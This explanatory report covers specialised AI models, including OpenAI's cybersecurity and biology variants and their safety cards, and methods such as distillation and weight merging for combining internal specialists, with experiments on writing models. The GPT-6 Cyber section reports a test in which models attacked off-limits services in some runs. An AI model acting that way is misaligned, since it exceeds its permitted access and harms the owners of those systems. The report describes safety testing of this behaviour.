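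In August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme offered security teams the third model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as well as its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with looser safeguards. Security teams had been complaining that AI models refused too much of their legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue gave approved customers Sol without the system-level filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained further to find unknown software flaws, develop ways of exploiting them, and refuse less often, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

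Blue is therefore a different configuration of a general model, and Red is a domain variant. If a customer's requests keep failing and Blue solves the problem, a filter was probably responsible. If only Red solves it, the refusals probably came from the model itself.

Red customers may not stay on one set of weights, either. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* describes `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` as an alias for the company's most advanced cybersecurity models, with `gpt-5.6-cyber` as the default snapshot. As with `chat-latest`, OpenAI can change the snapshot behind the name. Unlike most product pages, this one names the current snapshot.

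OpenAI released the fourth model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November with its own card. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as one for finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that it is a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training. OpenAI first offered it to a small group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest of the tier within weeks. By default, these customers' API requests must come from approved networks.

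Astra was already rated Critical for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework has no higher level, so OpenAI could have given the variant, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating without learning much from further tests, but it tested the variant anyway. One test of behaviour gave the model a hard problem to solve while surrounded by other services that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that written safety instructions reduced the rate to zero.

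A test like this is exactly what the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card lacks. OpenAI had changed how the model was supposed to behave, and it published a measurement of whether the change had worked. (The test wasn't only for specialists. The addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, a general model, includes a very similar one and came out ten days earlier.)

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. The card also cites Irregular, an outside AI security company, which found the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI and Irregular presumably used different tests, so this doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, but it does suggest that a developer's own comparison can overstate how much a variant differs from its parent.

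Google and Anthropic have also restricted access to their strongest models for security reasons, though apparently without training a separate cybersecurity version. Google gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon, its general model, in September 2026. A week later, Anthropic reorganised its programme for security professionals into three levels of access. Because Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share their weights, Anthropic can use one set of capability results for both. This is far less risky than reusing results after training a model further, as OpenAI does. Anthropic still has to test each model's safeguards separately.

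### More computation and newer snapshots

Safety findings should carry over most easily from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI describes Pro as GPT-5.5 with more computation running in parallel, so it involves no further training. According to the GPT-5.5 card, as quoted by the website 4o4 AI, OpenAI tests Pro separately only "in certain cases", where the additional computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

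That exception is important because extra computation can improve results without new weights, as it did for o3-pro. GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on four of the six biology risk tests in the table above, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 on three. Running the same weights with roughly ten times the computing budget raised the risk scores about as much as training on biology did, but Pro was better at virology and DNA design, while Rosalind was better at fixing unpublished protocols.

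Reasoning settings cause a similar problem within a single product. For an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people's conversations use it, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the most the models could do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains both choices and says the company applied the same safeguards as in the original GPT-5.6 card. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the safety results don't describe how the models behave at the highest reasoning setting.

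OpenAI has published similar documents for later updates. It published the document *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October 2026, the day it replaced the snapshot behind `chat-latest`. The document covers refusals, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations and several kinds of deception. OpenAI's index of these documents, *Deployment safety*, also lists an addendum for a second Luna update on 29 October.

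These updates weaken the practical case for leaving so much out of the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, even though Sol and Luna are not domain variants. If OpenAI can run a broad set of behavioural tests for a routine update to a chat model, it can presumably run them for a biology model that it has trained to refuse less.

A safety document sometimes comes out after the update it covers. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. People in distress had therefore been using the updated model for more than three weeks before OpenAI published its results in a card, although in this case the change seems to have been for the better. OpenAI also revises its cards after publication. According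 to ConductAtlas, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after its release, adding information about safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API.

### The documents compared

| Model | Parent | What changed | Document | Tested on the new version | Known to be carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Early o3 | Training on web research | Own card | Wide range, including new tests for browsing | Nothing, as o3 had no card yet |
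| GPT-5.5 Pro | Same weights as GPT-5.5 | More parallel computation | Part of GPT-5.5's card | Cases where computation could affect risk | Most results |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Life-science training, fewer biology refusals | Own card | Biology and chemistry, plus cybersecurity without scores | AI self-improvement, general capabilities and behaviour |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | A GPT-6 model, judging by the name | Newer life-science model | Addendum | Biology and chemistry | None known |
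| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Dated update | Own update | Safety at low reasoning, capability at high | Safeguards |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October 2026 | Earlier Sol and Luna | Dated update | Own update | Refusals, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations, alignment | None known |
| GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | Security training | Own card | Cybersecurity and staying within limits | None known |

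### Why a writing model gets less

Mistral documented its fiction model with a short description and a row of icons, while OpenAI's biology model has a card with ten tests. They differ partly because different companies made them, and nobody knows for certain how OpenAI would document a fiction model.

The subject matters too. OpenAI's framework requires it to assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, but sets no threshold for writing ability. A model for novelists could be better at every kind of prose than the model it was based on without coming close to any of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI also trained its biology and cybersecurity variants to refuse less, and it has to justify that decision to its own safety group and to the public.

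In February 2025, OpenAI's framework listed persuasion as one of four risk categories. That category was closer to writing, and would have been relevant to a model unusually good at influencing its readers. OpenAI removed it that April.

If OpenAI released a fiction model, it would probably publish at least an addendum to an existing system card. It published one for GPT-6.1 Terra, which it sells partly for its writing. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers refusals, jailbreaks, mental health and users under 18. Several of those tests would suit a roleplay model at least as well as an office assistant, given how attached some users of MiniMax's apps become to their characters. A system card for M2-her would be more useful if it reported the model's responses to lonely teenagers rather than its knowledge of virology.

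## Specialist models trained inside the lab and folded into one release

Internal specialists, the single-domain models that developers train but don't release, have no product name, price or system card. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from technical reports, usually by developers that make their finished models downloadable.

At least two of these reports mention writing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek listed writing tasks when it described its specialists in 2025, and the carmaker Xpeng trained one specialist partly on creative writing.

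### Why developers train specialists separately

When a developer runs reinforcement learning on all its tasks at once, improving one skill can make another worse. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports this problem in a model built for a company's own use. When the developers mixed tasks on following instructions with tasks on calling software, the model consistently got worse at following instructions. Long training on a single domain damaged general ability, so a model specialized this way was not fit to use alone. As a compromise, they trained three specialists separately and merged them.

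Separate runs are also easier to manage. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), Narayanan, Bou and colleagues found them more robust than a single run with a schedule of tasks, because the researchers could choose different settings for each run. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, says in *Command A* (2025) that separate runs let its teams work on different skills at the same time and combine the results later.

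### From one checkpoint to several specialists

The developer trains each specialist separately, starting from the same checkpoint, usually a base model or one already trained to follow instructions. Sharing the same starting weights keeps the specialists similar enough to combine. Cohere concluded that consistency between the specialists mattered more than getting the best possible score from each.

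Many developers then use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, a grader gives each answer a reward r, and the developer calculates how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a mathematics specialist makes four attempts at a question and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an A of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the rest less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question.

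A program can't check whether a story is good the way it can check a sum or run code. For tasks like this, DeepSeek writes marking guides and has a model grade the answers against them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model being trained also acts as the grader, and that this requires only a small set of human annotations. A developer could train a fiction specialist this way, but the specialist might learn to write the kind of fiction the model already grades highly.

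### Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers

The simplest way to combine specialists is to have each one answer many questions in its domain, throw out the bad answers and train a general model to reproduce the rest. The developer minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

where the sum runs over the questions x and the answers y that survived the filter, and p is the probability that a general model with weights θ would give that answer. The general model only needs the specialists' text, so it can have a completely different architecture.

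The chemistry model ether0 is a well-documented example. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, trained seven specialists from a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. One specialist handled all the multiple-choice questions and another handled three related kinds of problem about molecular structure. FutureHouse had 640,730 problems, on topics ranging from solubility to scent.

Narayanan and colleagues collected correct answers from throughout each specialist's training run, including from partly trained checkpoints. They removed answers with poor reasoning, text in other languages or undesirable molecular structures, and kept at most the two latest answers to each problem, which left 186,010. They fine-tuned the general model once on these answers and the examples they had used to start the specialists, then trained it for four days with reinforcement learning across all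 the tasks. The resulting model, ether0, is itself limited to a single domain, so a released specialist can be trained on answers from unreleased ones.

DeepSeek did much the same for a general model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned every specialist from the same base checkpoint, trained each one with a large amount of reinforcement learning, and used them to produce training data for the final model. Models trained on this data performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek gives no figures with this claim, so readers can't tell how small the gap was or whether it varied by domain.

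MiniMax also used this method for roleplay, when it had models tuned on different styles of text write dialogue for M2-her.

A specialist's weaknesses can carry over too. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, trained specialists in chemistry, physics and several languages, then trained other models on their filtered answers. These models ended up with nearly the same balance between domain skill and general ability as the specialists they learned from. The correlation was 0.96, and the pattern held even when the two models came from different families. A fiction specialist that had become worse at following instructions might therefore pass on that weakness along with its style, even if the developer had filtered its stories for quality.

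### On-policy distillation

A model that only copies finished answers gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the general model, called the student, write the answers itself while the specialists act as teachers:

1. The developer gives the student a prompt from one domain, such as coding.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The coding specialist reads the answer and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
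4. The developer updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The usual measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. At one position in the answer it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the specialist's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The developer averages this over all the positions in the student's answers.

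Suppose a student model has written "He put down the" and the next word can only be "cup" or "burden". The student gives each word a probability of 0.5, while a fiction specialist gives "cup" 0.9 and "burden" 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If an update changes the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

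A method that takes less computation considers only the word the student wrote and rewards it with log(q/p). In the example, "cup" gets a reward of +0.59 and "burden" gets −1.61. DeepSeek found that this method made the updates noisy and often made training unstable, so for *DeepSeek-V4* it compared probabilities across the full vocabulary. It used more than ten teachers, keeping their weights in central storage and loading them when needed, so these specialists are complete sets of weights and not just different settings of one model.

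The number of teachers has little effect on how much computing distillation takes. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialist teachers into a model with 250 billion weights. The developers sent each prompt to only one teacher, so having more teachers didn't increase the total computing needed to run them. A developer that already had such a system could add a writing specialist with little more computing than it takes to train one.

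Reverse divergence may not be ideal for fiction. It heavily penalises a student model for choosing words the teacher would rarely use, but penalises it less for omitting some of the teacher's less common choices. The Solar developers wanted this because it concentrates the student on continuations to which the teacher assigns high probability, but a novelist might find the results repetitive. Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is, and some developers use forward divergence instead. For example, *Micius-Flash* (2026), which covers a model for engineering work, describes a forward version that uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

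#### What Xiaomi gained and lost

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, published unusually clear before-and-after results in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It trained specialists for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, but none for writing. During distillation, it used the reward for each token that takes less compute and, by default, combined it with a reward for the whole answer. Where no specialist did better than the student, the report lists the student's earlier score as the best teacher's.

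| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

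The combined model roughly matched the specialists in mathematics and programming, but gained less than a third of the possible improvement in web research. Its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points. Xiaomi states that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain, but this is inconsistent with the results in its own table.

The drop in creative writing is a plausible side effect of training a student with six kinds of specialist and no writer, though it is only one result on one benchmark, and Xiaomi gives no margin of error. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the teachers for Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 included a frozen copy of the student, to limit drift on prompts where the other teachers would have pushed it toward unfamiliar outputs. This might keep a model's prose from getting worse, but it wouldn't give the model a better writer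 to learn from.

### Merging the weights

A developer can also combine specialists without having them answer any questions. If they all started from the same checkpoint θ₀, it can add up the changes that training made to each one:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λ_d (θ_d − θ₀)

Here θ_d is the specialist for domain d, and λ_d controls how much of its change the developer keeps. This invented example merges a fiction specialist and a coding specialist with three weights each:

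| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Fiction specialist | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Coding specialist | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Merged, each λ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Merged, each λ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Fiction training raised the first weight by 0.4, and coding training didn't change it. The merged model keeps half of that increase with λ at 0.5 and all of it with λ at 1. The two specialists moved the third weight by 0.2 in opposite directions, so their changes cancel out at either setting, and the merged model loses whatever both had learned there. A popular refinement called TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the remaining changes to a weight differ in direction, keeps only those in the dominant direction.

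For *Command A*, Cohere trained six specialists by supervised fine-tuning and merged them, then trained six more from the merged model by reinforcement learning and merged those. The specialists covered code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, languages and long texts. The process produced 16 models: the first instruction-following model, the 12 specialists, the two merged models and the polished final version, which is the product. Cohere published some test results for the code specialist but doesn't appear to have released it.

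Cohere chose the λ values by hand through trial and error, and more complicated merging methods gave no significant improvement. Each merge needed little computation, but checking it was demanding because the company tracked 500 measures. Some specialists damaged the others' skills when merged, sometimes because of small differences in style or formatting, so Cohere included a little data from other domains in each specialist's training. On most reasoning benchmarks, the merged model stayed within a few percentage points of the specialists.

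The K2 Team also chose to merge its five specialists rather than use on-policy distillation. *K2-Horizon* reports that the team applied its special merging method only to the parts of the network that process every token, because all the specialists had changed those parts. Extending the method to the parts that process only some tokens brought no measurable gain.

How the developer trained the specialists also affects how well they merge. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that merging with TIES lowered performance by an average of 7.1% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 19% for models trained by supervised fine-tuning. With plain averaging, the drops were closer, at 17% and 22%.

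#### Using the specialists' own text to guide the merge

Adding up the changes ignores which weights matter for which kind of text. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) have each specialist answer questions in its own domain, then measure the inputs to each layer as the specialist processes those answers. They choose merged weights that reproduce each specialist's outputs on its own inputs as closely as possible. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it requires no further training.

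In the example above, suppose that only fiction uses the first weight and only code uses the second. The merged model can then keep both changes in full. If fiction also uses the third weight ten times as heavily as code (measured by the average squared input, and ignoring correlations between inputs), the best change to it is (−0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) / 11, or about −0.16. The merged weights are 1.4, 1.6 and 0.34. The third is closer to the fiction specialist's value than to the code specialist's because fiction uses that weight more heavily.

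Yang, Fan and colleagues tested the method on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose mathematics and code specialists are publicly available. The merged model averaged 61.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the code specialist. Its average was higher because it was fairly good at both subjects, while each specialist was much weaker outside its own. On AIME 2025, the merged model scored 38.3%, five points below the mathematics specialist.

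The results depended heavily on which answers were used. Some of the mathematics specialist's answers ended in a loop that repeated until the length limit. These answers were rare, but they were so long that they distorted the measurements. Removing them raised the merged model's AIME 2025 score from the level of simple addition to that of the specialist, when both models ran at the same numerical precision. Using answers written by the merged model, as on-policy distillation would, brought no improvement. The main comparisons are with the two specialists and with simple addition, so they don't show whether the method can replace trained distillation.

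### Which route works best

*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 654 million weights for robots and cars, which Xpeng built from five specialists. Xpeng compared a merge with on-policy distillation, using the same specialists for both. The first column below gives the scores of the general checkpoint that all five started from.

| Test | Shared start | Specialist | TIES merge | Distilled model |
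|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.0 | 83.9 | 68.9 | 78.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 70.1 | 13.4 | 46.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 45.8 | 77.5 | 38.5 | 75.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 1.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 10.2 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 1.2 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |

Distillation beat merging on all 13 tests Xpeng reported, and the merged model was sometimes worse than the checkpoint the specialists started from. But Xpeng tried only one merging method, on a very small model, and did no further training after the merge. Cohere and the K2 Team got good results from merging much larger models. DeepSeek, whose models are even larger, chose distillation because it thought merging often made performance worse, so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

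The best approach may be to merge the specialists first and then distil. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined five specialists that work with images and text. Their base model averaged 58.1 over five domains. Merging the specialists with equal merging coefficients (λ) raised the average to 67.6, which matched the base model after 200 distillation updates. After 50 distillation updates, the merged model reached 69.8, close to the 70.9 from using the best specialist in each domain.

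A second merge, with λ values the researchers had tuned by hand, also ended at 69.8. The starting point mattered more than any method they tested for sampling the prompts or measuring the divergence. This is strong evidence for their five domains, which included reading documents and operating a computer screen, but none of the five was prose. Chang and colleagues also cite a study of text specialists in which an equal merge closed less than half of the gap to the teachers, while theirs closed 67% on the same measure.

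Developers could choose by compute when the methods' scores are close. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) finds that merging takes almost no compute once the specialists exist, that training on all the domains together avoids the compute needed to make specialists, and that on-policy distillation learns fastest but uses the most compute overall. Distillation uses especially large amounts of compute when each task takes many steps, because the student has to attempt the tasks again. For such tasks, *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) proposes training the student on the specialists' saved attempts instead.

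### Whether any of the specialists are writers

| Model | Specialists | Is writing among them? | Main way of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | Code, safety, retrieved documents, mathematics, languages, long texts | No | Merging |
| ether0 | Seven for chemistry | No | Fine-tuning on answers |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mathematics, programming, logic, three kinds of agent work, and apparently writing and general questions | Probably | Fine-tuning on answers |
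| MiMo-V2-Flash | Search, coding, tool use, mathematics, reasoning, safety | No | On-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten, including mathematics and coding | Not stated | On-policy distillation |
| IronLLM-0.6B | Mathematics, code, instructions, multiple choice, open-ended questions | Partly | On-policy distillation |
| K2-Horizon | Search, knowledge work, tool use, science, instructions | No | Merging |

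DeepSeek says that for V3.2 it developed a specialist model for each task and that, "in addition to writing tasks and general question-answering", its framework covers six specialised domains. This most naturally means there were eight kinds of specialist, including one for writing, but DeepSeek could also have meant that only the six domains had specialists. It doesn't explain whether the writing tasks were short stories, business letters or something else.

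For V4, DeepSeek adapted the same process for training specialists, so a writing specialist may have been among the teachers. The number of teachers is weak evidence for this, because DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek tested the finished model's writing and called Chinese writing one of the main uses of its products. In creative writing, V4 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on quality in 77.5% of comparisons, but on the hardest prompts it lost narrowly to Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek reports these results only for the combined model, so they don't show whether a specialist used to train it wrote better.

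Yang, Jiao and colleagues at Xpeng give more detail. They trained their open-ended specialist with a reward model based on human preferences, using data that included creative writing, editing, roleplay and factual questions. They also used the specialists to train a second, lighter product, so one unreleased model can influence several released ones. The open-ended specialist scored higher than the distilled model on AlpacaEval and slightly lower on ArenaHard. Neither test specifically measures fiction, but the scores give no reason to think that Xpeng kept back a model that was much better at writing.

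Cohere trained the whole model for writing style after the last merge, instead of building a specialist. It repeatedly trained the model on preferred answers until human ratings stopped improving. Cohere left this step until the end because tone and style affect every kind of answer, whereas code or mathematics can be developed separately. Other developers may see prose the same way, which would help explain why so few list a writing specialist.

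### Developers that publish less

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about how they post-train their general models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use internal specialists, let alone writing specialists. *Replay, Don't Resample* states that leading developers' pipelines often train domain specialists and then combine them, but the commercial pipeline it describes in most detail is Xiaomi's, which is already public. Developers that publish their methods may also differ from those that don't.

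*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists public software for on-policy distillation, including official examples from Thinking Machines Lab that use several teacher models. Closed developers with large budgets and their own training software would have little trouble using the same method to combine specialist models into one release.

The model Sam Altman described in March 2025 may have been an internal specialist. OpenAI could have used it as a teacher for GPT-5 without selling it, but that is speculation.

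GPT-5.2's weaker prose looks a little like the drop in Xiaomi's creative writing score, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained a specialist model, because the same problem could have occurred without one.

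## Experiments on what specialising a model gains and costs

A separate writing model is worth making only if the extra training improves its prose more than a good prompt would, without making it too much worse at other tasks. Researchers have tested both conditions in controlled experiments, mostly on open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, which are probably much smaller than the flagship models of OpenAI or Anthropic. The results are therefore better evidence of what specialising can do to a model than of what happens inside those companies.

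### Training small models to write

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied three small chat models, each specialised for long-form writing through supervised fine-tuning on writing requests and then reinforcement learning.

During reinforcement learning, another model, Qwen-Plus, compared each new answer with a reference answer to the same request. The writing model received a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The references came from the writing model itself and four stronger models, and were ranked from worst to best. Whenever the writing model's answer beat a reference, its later answers to that request were compared with the next one up. For a ghost story, the first reference might be the model's own earlier attempt, and a later one might be GPT-4o's.

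The researchers also selected the requests that left the most room for improvement, which they measured as

p = max(sⱼ) − s

where s is the score of the writing model's answer and max(sⱼ) is the score of the best rival's. If the ghost story scored 6 and the best rival's scored 9, p would be 3. A sonnet request on which they scored 8 and 8.5 would have a p of only 0.5, so it would be less useful for training.

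This table gives the results on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | Writing training | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 73.2 | 49.3 | 87.2 | 69.9 |
| | Fine-tuning | 83.7 | 70.2 | 92.6 | 82.2 |
| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 87.2 | 73.2 | 93.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 72.7 | 56.9 | 89.2 | 72.9 |
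| | Fine-tuning | 85.0 | 79.3 | 93.8 | 86.0 |
| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 83.2 | 94.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 66.6 | 48.8 | 80.8 | 65.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 83.8 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 84.0 |
| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 87.1 | 82.7 | 92.1 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | None by the researchers | 83.4 | 80.5 | 92.9 | 85.6 |

About 84% of each model's average gain came from fine-tuning, the simpler method. Adding more examples soon stopped helping, and doubling them from 12,000 to 24,000 left the smaller Qwen model's average slightly lower. Reinforcement learning added another two or three points. But when the researchers always used the best available reference, the smaller Qwen model's WritingBench score fell to 82.5, below its score before reinforcement learning, probably because it almost never beat that reference.

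According to the table, a Llama model with 8 billion weights writes better than GPT-4o. That is hard to believe, and the likeliest explanation is that other models did the grading. The fine-tuning examples came from WritingBench's own training set, so the specialists had practised for one of the three tests. Qwen-Plus agreed with human judges only about 75% of the time, and judge models tend to favour whichever answer comes first. (Lei and colleagues always put the writing model's answer second, to make winning harder.)

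The researchers used different judges for the benchmarks than for training, and replacing Qwen-Plus with a DeepSeek model during training barely changed the results. The specialists had therefore not simply learned to write answers that Qwen-Plus scores highly. They may still have learned to write answers that judge models in general score highly, if these models all give higher scores to, say, long and tidy answers. Human annotators compared answers to 100 requests and preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to those that had only been fine-tuned. This supports the last two or three points of the gain, which came from reinforcement learning, but not the much larger gain from fine-tuning.

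The side effects were small. The smaller Qwen model lost about two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Llama lost one. Fine-tuning made both slightly worse at reasoning about long documents, but reinforcement learning then made them better than the original chat models. Neither test measures whether the specialists still refused harmful requests.

The training was cheap as well. Preparing the data took about $609 in fees and 76 GPU hours, and each reinforcement learning run took about $54 in fees and 192 GPU hours. A large developer could easily afford to do this many times.

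### What readers preferred

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people to judge prose by human writers and AI models. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) to produce excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers were given 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

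For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained the copy to produce each passage from its description. They excluded the original passages used for the test from the training data, so the copies couldn't have memorised the answers.

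The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts. When judging style, participants also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. When judging quality, they chose the better piece of writing. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Chose AI |
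|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. Each one divides the odds of a reader choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of a reader choosing the human one. If p is the probability of choosing AI, the ratio is

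OR = [p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means the MFA writers chose the AI excerpt nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The study reports the percentages for fine-tuned AI, while the approximate percentages for prompted AI are calculated from this formula.

The most important change is in the second row. When the models had only a prompt, expert readers thought the human excerpt was better nearly three-quarters of the time. After fine-tuning, they slightly preferred the AI excerpt. The prompt was much more detailed than most users would write, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning can improve prose in ways that instructions can't, at least with the models of that time. Part of the improvement came from removing habits that experts dislike. In the prompted excerpts, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between an excerpt sounding like AI and the MFA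 writers preferring the other one. After fine-tuning, that share was too small to distinguish from zero.

General readers already preferred the prompted AI's writing, so a company that measures quality by asking ordinary customers might see little need for a separate model. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and ease of reading, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A developer that trains on general readers' preferences could therefore end up with a model that experts dislike, without seeing the problem in its own ratings.

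That paper reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. These figures are higher than those in the table, probably because they count the majority verdict of the three experts who read each pair. If three independent readers each choose the human excerpt 73.5% of the time, the majority will choose it about 83% of the time. The same 28 experts took part in both studies, so the second paper is not an independent replication.

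The comparison has other limits. The fine-tuned condition used only GPT-4o and 30 authors, while the prompted condition used three models and 50 authors. Each fine-tuned copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human ones, so the second half of the table depends on 30 pieces of AI writing. An author-by-author comparison of the two conditions shows a more modest effect. Fine-tuning increased the preference for AI on quality by a median of 13.4 percentage points, and the preference fell or stayed the same for six of the 30 authors. The writers were also imitating someone else, so they may not have produced their best work.

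Chakrabarty and colleagues made 30 models, one for each of 30 authors, but did not make a general fiction model. A model trained on all the authors together might learn to avoid clichés and still have no particular voice. Readers also can't tell from a 450-word excerpt whether a model can keep a plot coherent for a whole novel.

Making an author model and generating enough text to fill a novel cost a median of $81, excluding the work of turning that text into a novel. Customers could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's ordinary service, so anyone with the books and about $81 could make such a model, and OpenAI would have no reason to announce it as its own version. A developer would also have a legal reason for caution, since Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that copying an author's books to build a model that imitates the author should not count as fair use.

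### Whether training for one skill damages another

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, give a simple account of how different skills can interfere with each other. When a developer trains on several domains at once, a single update changes the error L in domain e by approximately

ΔLₑ ≈ −η [λₑ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩]

where η is the size of the update, λ is the share of training given to each domain, g is the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would increase that domain's error fastest), and the sum covers the other domains. The last term is positive when two domains pull the weights in similar directions and negative when they conflict.

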